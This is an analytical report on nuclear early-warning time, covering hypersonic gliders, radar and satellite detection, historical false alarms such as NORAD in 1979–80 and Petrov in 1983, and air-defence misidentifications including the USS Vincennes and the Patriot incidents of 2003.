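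Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, worked out which of these matters more. They took the aerodynamic properties of the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, from earlier analysis of its flight tests. They simulated launching a glider and a ballistic warhead, each weighing 1,000 kg, on the same type of rocket, so that any difference in arrival time came from the route and the effects of the air.

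In the main case, the glider starts gliding about ten minutes after launch, 49 km up and 3,100 km from the launch point, at 6.1 km per second. Drag then slows it steadily. A glider that begins at 6 km per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 km. Turning slows it further, because the vehicle must roll and use part of its lift to go sideways.

Tracy and Wright compared flight times over distances of roughly 6,000 to 8,500 km. The ballistic missile on a low path arrived first, followed by the glider and, a little later, the ballistic missile on the standard high path. The advantage of the low ballistic path grew with distance. They concluded that gliders would not reduce the time a warhead needs to travel between the United States, Russia and China.

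That conclusion depends on comparing gliders with missiles on low ballistic paths. A glider saves some time compared with a missile on the standard path, which the CIA expected Soviet submarines to use. But a government could already at least match the glider's speed by flying an existing missile on a low path, if it accepted the loss of accuracy.

#### What radars and satellites can see

Gliders do make a large difference to ground radar, because they stay below its horizon for much longer. Ignoring the small effect of the air on radar beams, the greatest distance at which a radar at sea level can see something at height *h* is:

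distance = √(2Rh + h²)

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. For a ballistic warhead 1,000 km up, the answer is about 3,700 km. For a glider that has slowed to 3.5 km per second and sunk to 37 km, it is about 690 km. A radar beside the target would pick up the ballistic warhead not long after the top of its arc, with more than a third of its flight to go. It would have the glider in view for only three or four minutes. Radars placed further forward could see a glider pass, but it might also fly around them.

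Satellites don't have this problem because they look down from above. A long-range glider is launched on a large rocket, whose plume is as bright as any other long-range missile's. The glider then gets hot enough to keep glowing in the infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated surface temperatures well above 1,000 kelvin for much of the flight, while a ballistic warhead coasting through space stays below about 300 kelvin.

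They compared the glider's glow with what American satellite sensors can detect. For the older Defense Support Program satellites, they used a threshold that other researchers had derived from Iraqi Scud launches in the 1991 Gulf War. The glow of a glider starting at 6 km per second would stay above that threshold for the first 19 minutes, which covers about three quarters of its maximum range. For the newer Space-Based Infrared System, they relied on a 2004 study of a hypothetical satellite of that type, because the system's real performance is mostly secret. Such a satellite would detect the glider for almost the whole flight. The temperature and brightness calculations closely match those of another research group, so the physics is more trustworthy than the assumptions about the sensors.

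Tracy and Wright infer that gliders are unlikely to reduce a defender's response time by much. This holds for the first alarm but is less convincing for confirmation, because American procedure is to seek it from a second sensor that works on a different principle. In Blair's timetable, radar confirmation arrives between 12 and 20 minutes before impact. A glider that radar doesn't detect until three or four minutes before impact could remove most of that time without reaching its target any sooner. Leaders would then have to either act on satellite data alone or wait until it is too late to fire the silo missiles.

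The result also depends on who is being attacked. Tracy and Wright describe American and Russian satellite warning as long established, and China as building a system with reported Russian help. But the physicist Theodore Postol argues in *A Route to Armageddon* (2022) that severe shortcomings in Russia's satellite sensors, together with growing American firepower, have forced the country into a "doomsday posture". If he is right, a state that depends mainly on ground radars could have much less warning of a glider that American satellites would follow from launch.

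#### Later work and open objections

Tracy and Wright modelled only one older glider, the HTV-2. Newer vehicles may produce more lift for the same drag and hold their speed better. Choosing the HTV-2 was reasonable because its test data were available and Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had already analysed them to calculate how much warning a glider would give. The two models give similar estimates of how far it could fly, about 7,500 km in Acton's and 7,630 km in theirs, but this agreement is only a modest check because Tracy and Wright built partly on Acton's results.

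The online supplement to *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) addresses the objection by examining gliders with better aerodynamics and the possible role of new satellite sensors. In the paper itself, Wright and Tracy argue that a glider must keep up its speed throughout the glide to evade missile defences, which is difficult because drag constantly slows it. They also compare gliders with manoeuvring warheads on ballistic missiles, an older way of gaining some of the same agility. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024) covers weapons whose engines run throughout the flight. The 2021 article had already concluded that these were unlikely to match the speed or range of gliders.

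The intercontinental results do not establish how gliders perform over a few hundred or a couple of thousand kilometres, where drag has less time to slow them. Gliders may matter most at those distances, against ships and air bases.

Tracy and Wright also tried to explain why exaggerated claims persisted. They argued that the need to win funding from Congress and the desire to keep up with rivals encouraged Pentagon organisations to promote such claims. This explanation relies on sociological studies of earlier missile programmes and is harder to verify than the flight modelling. If it is right, a weapon can change the perceived balance of power without changing how much time anyone has to respond.

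### Slow missiles that nobody sees

A subsonic cruise missile may give its target less warning than a much faster ballistic missile. It needs at least an hour and a half to cover the 1,850 km that a Trident on a low trajectory covers in seven minutes, but it leaves no large, hot plume for satellites to detect, and it flies so low that the horizon hides it from distant radars.

Blair thought that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Satellite Today (2006) reported Russian-born analyst Pavel Podvig's view that Russian warning systems would also be unlikely to detect American cruise missiles, because the systems are set up to detect the signature of an intercontinental missile. Postol added that a cruise missile emerges from the sea low and with a small signature.

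In the worst case, warning time is therefore zero. This seriously threatens leaders and command posts, but the danger differs from that of a fast ballistic missile, because a government that receives no warning cannot launch hastily in response to one. The pressure comes earlier, during a crisis, when a government that knows it might get no warning may put its forces on alert or delegate authority before there is anything to detect.

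### Missiles close to their targets

Governments can also shorten flight time by placing ordinary missiles closer to their targets, as the United States did with the Pershing II in West Germany in the 1980s. The clearest current case is the Oreshnik, a Russian intermediate-range ballistic missile. It probably consists of the first two stages of an intercontinental missile and has a range of around 3,500 km with several warheads (Lewis, 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*).

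President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus announced the Oreshnik missile's arrival in December 2025. Lewis and two colleagues identified the likely site from satellite images as Krichev-6, a disused airfield in the east of the country. The clearest sign was a rebuilt railhead, which Russia's strategic missile units normally have and its army missile units generally do not. Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026), a collection of dated press reports, cites an estimate by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, of up to ten launchers on a temporary basis. It also notes that sources disagree about whether Russia has confirmed using mobile launchers.

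The deployment appeared to be continuing in autumn 2026. In September, the Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* quoted the head of Ukrainian military intelligence to that effect. In October, *В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, described the missile as stationed in Belarus to protect the western edge of Russia's alliance.

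Russian state media claimed that an Oreshnik could reach an air base in Poland in 11 minutes. That is believable, because Gronlund and Wright's figure for a standard path was 12.5 minutes over 1,850 km, and all of Poland is closer to Krichev than that. The Krichev airfield is five kilometres from the Russian border, so moving the missile there from the nearest Russian soil saves only a second or two and has hardly changed warning time in Europe. Unnamed Russian experts quoted by Lewis argued against basing it further west, where enemy air defences might hit it during its ascent. The deployment's effects were political, since it tied Belarus to the weapon and gave Russia something to announce.

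Eleven minutes would still be far too short for the sequence of conferences in Blair's timetable. But Poland has no nuclear missiles to fire on warning, and Britain and France keep most of their warheads on submarines. The countries in range would first use those minutes to shelter people, get aircraft off the ground and attempt an interception.

In 2024 the US Army took a Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines. That year Washington and Berlin also announced that temporary deployments of Tomahawks, SM-6 missiles and a hypersonic glider would begin in Germany in 2026. Tomahawks are slower than sound, but defenders worry about detecting them late. A glider based in Germany would also shorten the flight, because it would start so close to Russia.

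#### India and Pakistan

For neighbours, no new technology is necessary. Islamabad and New Delhi are roughly 700 km apart. Over short distances, and leaving out the air, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, the flight time of a ballistic missile on its most efficient path is:

time = √(2 × distance ÷ g)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 700 km the result is a little over six minutes. The same formula gives about ten minutes for 1,850 km, where Gronlund and Wright's fuller model gave 12.5, so the true figure for the two capitals is probably seven or eight. A launch from nearer the border would take less.

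If they followed Blair's stages, neither government could complete a conference in that time, let alone decide. Both have simpler command systems than the United States, which might save minutes. Saltini and colleagues point out that both place their command hubs close to their political centres, with less supporting infrastructure, which raises the risk of a single point of failure.

### Not knowing the target or the warhead

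A government may detect a glider promptly and still not know its target, because gliders can turn. Tracy and Wright estimated that once a glider had cooled too much for a modern satellite to see, it could still travel about 200 km to either side and 400 km ahead, an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radar would then begin to narrow that area. Earlier in the flight the area is much larger. Ten minutes after launch, an officer could confidently report an attack but be unable to say whether it was heading for a missile field, a naval base or another country.

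The warhead can be even harder to identify. An Oreshnik can carry up to six nuclear warheads or containers of inert metal darts. Russia fired 36 such darts at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The Kyiv Independent counts three known attacks with the missile, most recently in May 2026, all of them non-nuclear and causing little damage. Satellites would detect the same kind of launch with either payload. After the attacks in Ukraine, officers may expect darts, which would make a false alarm less likely but a real nuclear attack harder to recognise.

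In 2006, when the Pentagon was considering conventional warheads for Trident missiles, Podvig warned that Russia could mistake the launch of such a missile for the start of a nuclear attack. Saltini and colleagues write that many American command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an adversary may be unable to tell which kind of operation it is watching.

Extra minutes help when a missile's flight is short or its detection is late, but they do little to resolve uncertainty about the warhead if no sensor can identify it before it lands. A government that relies on launch on warning has to guess what the warhead is before the impact reveals it.

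### What the timetables leave out

All these budgets give each stage a fixed number of minutes and assume that people will do what the plan assigns them. The notes to Blair's timetable give reasons to doubt this. Up to a dozen senior advisers and commanders are supposed to join the emergency conference, but some have failed to join in time during real events and exercises. Those who join listen in silence unless the president asks for their views. A call to the president's mobile phone might bypass the formal conference.

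Calculating that seven minutes remain does not show whether a president would spend them questioning the evidence, choosing among targets or trying to reach someone who was not on the call, or whether three more minutes would lead to a better decision. Mistakes also occur after the decision, in the stages that look most mechanical. Blair wrote that he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

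## False alarms and what operators did with the time

The fullest public records of how people used the time during false alarms are American ones from 1979 and 1980. At the time, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed most of the data from satellites and radars. It passed the results to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command.

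After a series of errors, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described three levels of emergency conference. At the first, duty officers at the command posts compare what they can see. The second, a threat assessment conference, brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect the forces. The third adds the president. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences at the first level and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms reached the second level, and none reached the third.

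One of those four involved real missiles. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands during training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the conference five minutes later, once they knew where the missiles would land.

### Why a second sensor matters

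At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom about another alarm. Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom (1979) reported later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which was predicted to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Procedure called for the duty officer to start a more urgent call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

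Hart and Goldwater traced the alarm to part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom telling Brzezinski that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

A calculation shows why the duty officer was right to want a second radar. Suppose the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 moments without an attack. The table shows the expected results for 10 million moments.

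| | Attack | No attack | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moments | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| One sensor gives an alarm | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor also gives an alarm | 980 | 10 | 99% |

One alarm from a very good sensor therefore means only about a 9 per cent chance of a real attack, because attacks are so rare. If the second sensor, which should also detect a real attack, gives no alarm, the chance drops to about 0.1 per cent. A government that has to act before its radars can check a satellite's alarm is acting on about a 9 per cent chance of a real attack.

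The second alarm is much weaker evidence of an attack if both sensors can give a false alarm for the same reason. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, two alarms mean only about a 50 per cent chance of attack. If every false alarm has a shared cause, the second alarm leaves the chance at 9 per cent. Two working radars might both track the same piece of falling debris, which is why American procedure prefers a radar and an infrared satellite to two radars.

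Officers' estimate of the chance of attack before any alarm matters as much as the sensors. In a severe crisis, they might put it at 1 in 100. A single alarm would then raise it to 91 per cent, and it would still be 9 per cent if the second sensor stayed silent. A faulty signal that officers dismiss in a quiet week could therefore look decisive in a crisis.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

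On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), David Wright stressed how convincing the display looked and wrote that it showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

Later that month, Odom forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown reported that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, because some sensors also sent them data directly. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

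The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* instead gives eight minutes from when the data appeared to when NORAD judged that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different judgements. They differ by two minutes, which is more than a quarter of the time that Blair's timetable leaves a president to deliberate.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, although neither Carter nor Brown was aboard. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his account is the stronger evidence because he gave it in a top-secret memo within two weeks of the event.

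The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow moved into the live warning display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Four months later Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure or say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money.

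All the screens that showed the attack drew on NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The direct links to the sensors exposed the error.

Carter wrote on Brown's memo that Brown should have told him immediately and that this was "a serious mistake", according to source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that nobody could work out from the memo what had happened.

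#### The three o'clock phone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later headed the CIA. Gates recounted what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say other warning systems showed no launches.

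The date of the call is uncertain, since the National Security Archive's 2012 account gives 9 November 1979 and Kimball gives 3 June 1980. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which fits November, but the hour fits June better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. A National Security Archive headline also quotes Odom as saying that he had monitored the June conference call. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the two alarms in memory. The story is plausible evidence that an adviser waited for confirmation before waking the president, but poor evidence of the minute-by-minute timing.

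### June 1980: a faulty chip

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is easier to follow. Most of the times below come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
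| 6 | The screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly reported by the early-warning radars |
| 12 | A Pentagon screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| 12–32 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first-level conference and then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

During the first conference, a display showed that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed. Officers recognised the data as false within minutes because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers.

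Even the official accounts are hard to reconcile in detail. Podvig noticed differences between the documents when he tried to reconstruct the June alarms on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) wrote that the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds, a much shorter duration than the one in the table. Borning may have been timing a different moment, because *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) says officers recognised the error within two to three minutes.

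The fault was in a small computer that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles.

The same fault had produced a six-second alarm on 28 May. After 3 June, NORAD left the computers in the same configuration to see whether the error would recur. It did on 6 June. A software fix meant to catch the error failed, and crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

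#### Acting before the answer is known

Strategic Air Command deliberately alerted its crews before anyone had checked the data. Brown explained that in the 1950s and 1960s the United States had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, so crews had to prepare to take off after any warning, however doubtful. In the first minutes, officers took a step they could reverse, which gave them time to check whether the attack was real.

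Such steps can set off others that continue after the threat has been ruled out. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post. According to Hart and Goldwater, the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In Washington, the president's emergency command plane taxied into position. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, the watch officer held it there once the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

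Reversible steps can also frighten a rival. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, starting a chain reaction. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed defence official who could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. In this case, a computer fault would have started the spiral that Schelling described.

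After June, Strategic Air Command required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting crews. This added a second check but used some seconds of warning time. NORAD also replaced the faulty device by switching to a backup computer that sent the same information to every command post. A future fault in the backup could therefore put the same false attack on every screen, and officers would lose one of the clues that had exposed the June error, which was that the screens disagreed. Modern software that merges data from many sensors into one picture carries a similar risk if officers can no longer see each sensor's data separately.

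### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the computer reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the alarm came during a period of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe.

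Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today, he later gave three reasons: he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing unusual. Investigators eventually found that the satellite Cosmos 1382 had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches, according to *Nuclear Near Miss* in Johnson's Russia List. Engineers then rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

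Petrov's first judgement had to rest on the small number of missiles reported and his doubts about the satellites, because the radars could not help him yet. Missiles from the United States would have taken several minutes to come above the radars' horizon, so the screens would have been clear at first even in a real attack. Clear screens became strong evidence of a false alarm only once the missiles should have been visible.

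His reasoning about the number was sound for an American attack in 1983. It would be less reassuring if the attacker had few missiles or aimed to kill a government's leaders with a handful of warheads, because a government that expects a small attack cannot dismiss a small alarm as easily.

In an essay on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig questions the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He thinks it unlikely that Petrov single-handedly prevented a strike, and he warns that people build convenient narratives around such episodes. Other writers hold that procedure required Petrov to recommend a launch and that a different officer might have done so. Both claims can be true, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to accept the recommendation. Most of the public story depends on Petrov's recollections, which emerged in the 1990s, and outsiders know much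 less about what his superiors saw and thought that night.

### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large rocket climbing from a region where American submarines might operate. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

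The sensors had correctly detected the launch of a large rocket. Even one missile was cause for concern, because Russian planners feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack. In Blair's account, officers needed about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia, which left them a few minutes before the deadline for a response. They settled the question by watching where the rocket was going, without help from a second type of sensor.

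President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his nuclear command system. If he did, this alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the American ones. Kimball lists the episode among the dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. But Yeltsin's statement does not show that he considered launching anything. The system may have alerted him as a matter of routine, and he was speaking during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when appearing vigilant was politically useful.

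### India and Pakistan: real missiles and very little time

On 9 March 2022 a real missile from India landed in Pakistan. Pakistan's military said that its air defence centre detected a fast object over India at 6:43 p.m., saw it turn towards Pakistan, and recorded its fall near Mian Channu at 6:50. The missile had flown more than 100 km into Pakistan, but it carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Analysts widely identified it as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile.

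Two days later, India's defence ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. The Indian Air Force later dismissed three officers after an inquiry found they had not followed standard procedures. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately.

A second sensor would only have confirmed that a missile was coming from India. Pakistani officers needed to know whether anyone had meant to fire it and what it carried, and they could learn what it carried only when it hit. A telephone call could have told them that the launch was a mistake, but with at most seven minutes available, India would have had to notice the mistake and call almost at once. The two countries were not in a military crisis that evening, which made an accident easier to believe.

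During fighting in May 2025, India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the army's headquarters. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead.

Sanaullah, a politician describing an enemy's attack, had reason to make India look reckless. His figure is believable as the time left after a ground radar detected a low-flying missile. By the radar horizon formula, a radar at ground level can detect a missile flying at 100 metres from about 36 km away, and at 0.9 km per second the missile would hit 40 seconds later. The figure cannot be the whole flight time, because a missile travelling at roughly a kilometre per second needs several minutes to cover a few hundred kilometres.

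Officers might warn the base in that time, but they could not hold a conference. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif said the army chief telephoned him at about 2:30 a.m. on 10 May to report that missiles had just hit Nur Khan and other places. If that is accurate, Sharif, who chaired the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, had no time to make a decision before the missiles hit.

Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. Nobody outside its command knows how seriously officers took the possibility of a nuclear warhead, and days of conventional strikes may have led them to expect another conventional one. The episode is evidence that a state can get through such a moment by waiting for the impact. It is weaker evidence that a state would wait if it feared that the first impact would destroy its ability to respond.

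### How to read a near miss

People disagree about how close these alarms came to causing nuclear war. Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had come nowhere near unleashing one in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the machine's errors. The defence analyst Peter Huessy, writing for Warrior Maven, considers claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated and cites the Senate inquiry's finding that no conference had ever reached the presidential level.

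GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In an earlier report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, it had blamed poor management and inadequate computers. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have been jumpier if the same errors had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let the Pentagon avoid admitting deeper faults in the design of the command system. Blair worried that plans to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

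Counting safe outcomes cannot settle the dispute. If each of the four alarms that reached the second level had carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the United States would still have had about a two-in-three chance of surviving all four. The 147 possible threats are more informative, because if each had carried even a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been only about 5 per cent. Their safe outcomes are good evidence that an ordinary peacetime alarm carried a small risk. But they are little evidence about an alarm during a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba in 1962, because none of the 147 occurred in such a crisis.

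The sample is also biased because it includes only alarms that ended safely. An alarm that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it. Secrecy keeps other alarms out of the sample. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 for decades, and Brown had advised Carter to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Comparable Soviet and Russian records are even scarcer.

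A near miss is better measured by how many safeguards remained when someone stopped it. In June 1980, the direct sensor data, NORAD's clear screens, another level of conference and the president's decision all stood between the faulty chip and a launch. In 1983 there were fewer known safeguards, and in 1995 the alarm apparently reached the Russian president. By this measure, the American alarms support Hart and Goldwater's confidence better than the Russian ones do. But the measure works only if the safeguards are independent, because several officials who all trust the same screen amount to one safeguard.

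Within days of the alarm of 6 June, Odom, who had listened to some of these calls, urged Brzezinski to support plans that would let the United States absorb an attack and still respond under the president's control. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he wanted the country to respond at a moment of its own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

Officials also worried that officers might miss or mishandle a real attack. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed that confusion continued at the command posts even after officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with similar nonsense on their screens. An enemy able to feed false data into a warning system might try to cause that confusion.

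## Automated weapons and AI-supported targeting in combat

No one fired a weapon in response to the Cold War false alarms. Air-defence crews have faced the same problem at shorter range, with only minutes to judge whether an aircraft on their screens was attacking, and some fired on the wrong aircraft. The inquiries into three such cases help to distinguish machine errors from human ones.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Flight PS752, 2020 |
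|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Computers tracked aircraft; the captain decided to fire | Software classified targets in a largely automatic process; crews supervised | Radar tracked aircraft; an operator decided to fire |
| Time | 7 min 5 s from detection to decision | No public figure; Iraqi missiles flew for 3–7 min | About 5 min from take-off to shooting |
| What the machine showed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A friendly aircraft labelled as a missile | A real aircraft in the wrong direction |
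| What the crew believed | A diving F-14 fighter | An incoming missile | An attacker coming from the southwest |

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas. The airport was also a military base, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many targets at once and guide missiles to them. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, so the crew had to. They had orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

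Two mistakes made the airliner look like an attacking fighter. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator briefly received an identification code that Iranian F-14s used, although the Airbus was sending only a civilian code. He had to reset his equipment by hand to keep following a moving aircraft, and he may have left it set on Bandar Abbas, where it could have picked up a military plane on the ground. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator began reporting that it was descending, although the ship's recordings show that it climbed throughout the flight.

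Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. He had permission to fire when the plane was 20 miles away, but waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. At the airliner's speed, this gave him about another minute and a half. During that time he received false reports that the plane was descending, so waiting made it seem more dangerous. His missiles killed all 290 people on board.

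An officer had called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the plane was not flying towards his ship.

Medical experts told the investigators that the misreading might be explained by "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way may reject data that do not fit. Rogers's adviser on air threats also passed on the reports of a descent without checking the altitude on the small screen in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, thought the last of these reports might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because the plane was already low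 and close enough to attack. Both men thought Rogers had acted reasonably given the information he had, and the chairman held Iran mainly responsible.

When the findings leaked, Time reported that blame had fallen on the men rather than the machines. The sensors' data were accurate, but the design was partly at fault because the large screens that the commanders watched could not show altitude. The chairman recommended displays better suited to rapid decisions.

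The ships' data network may also have confused the crew. It first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131. In a popular account, repeated in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about 4474 after the network had given that number to a descending American jet. The official timeline does not record his question, but it confirms that the network reused 4474 and that someone on the Vincennes called up the new track with that number for five seconds. The aircraft on that track was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, but its real speed was about 380. The similar speeds suggest that the crew may have confused the two aircraft. If the popular account is right, part of the human error began with the way the network handled track numbers.

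### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. The psychologist John Hawley, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), called it one of the Pentagon's first tactical systems able to use lethal force with little human oversight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three airmen. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

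In the two shootings, the system erred first by classifying one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crews then accepted these classifications. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, had misread correct information from their system.

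The Board's public summary does not give the number of seconds the crews had. Slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of one Iraqi missile type at three to four minutes and of another at six to seven, and a battery's radar would detect a missile for only part of that time. According to the slides, failing to launch at a real missile might lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. That difference gives a crew reason to fire on weak evidence.

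That makes sense when most objects in the sky are missiles, but in 2003 nearly all of them were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The two mistaken shootings amount to an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 missions, but the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets in the Board's account. Nuclear alarms have the same problem because real attacks are rare.

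The crews also had little information to check the software against. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. According to MIT Technology Review, the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended manual operation. That would have given crews more control, but not the information they lacked. The briefing warned against "autonomous fire units", air-defence jargon for batteries that have lost contact with their headquarters, whatever mode their software is in. A British inquiry into the loss of the British fighter also named the battery's autonomous operation as a contributory factor.

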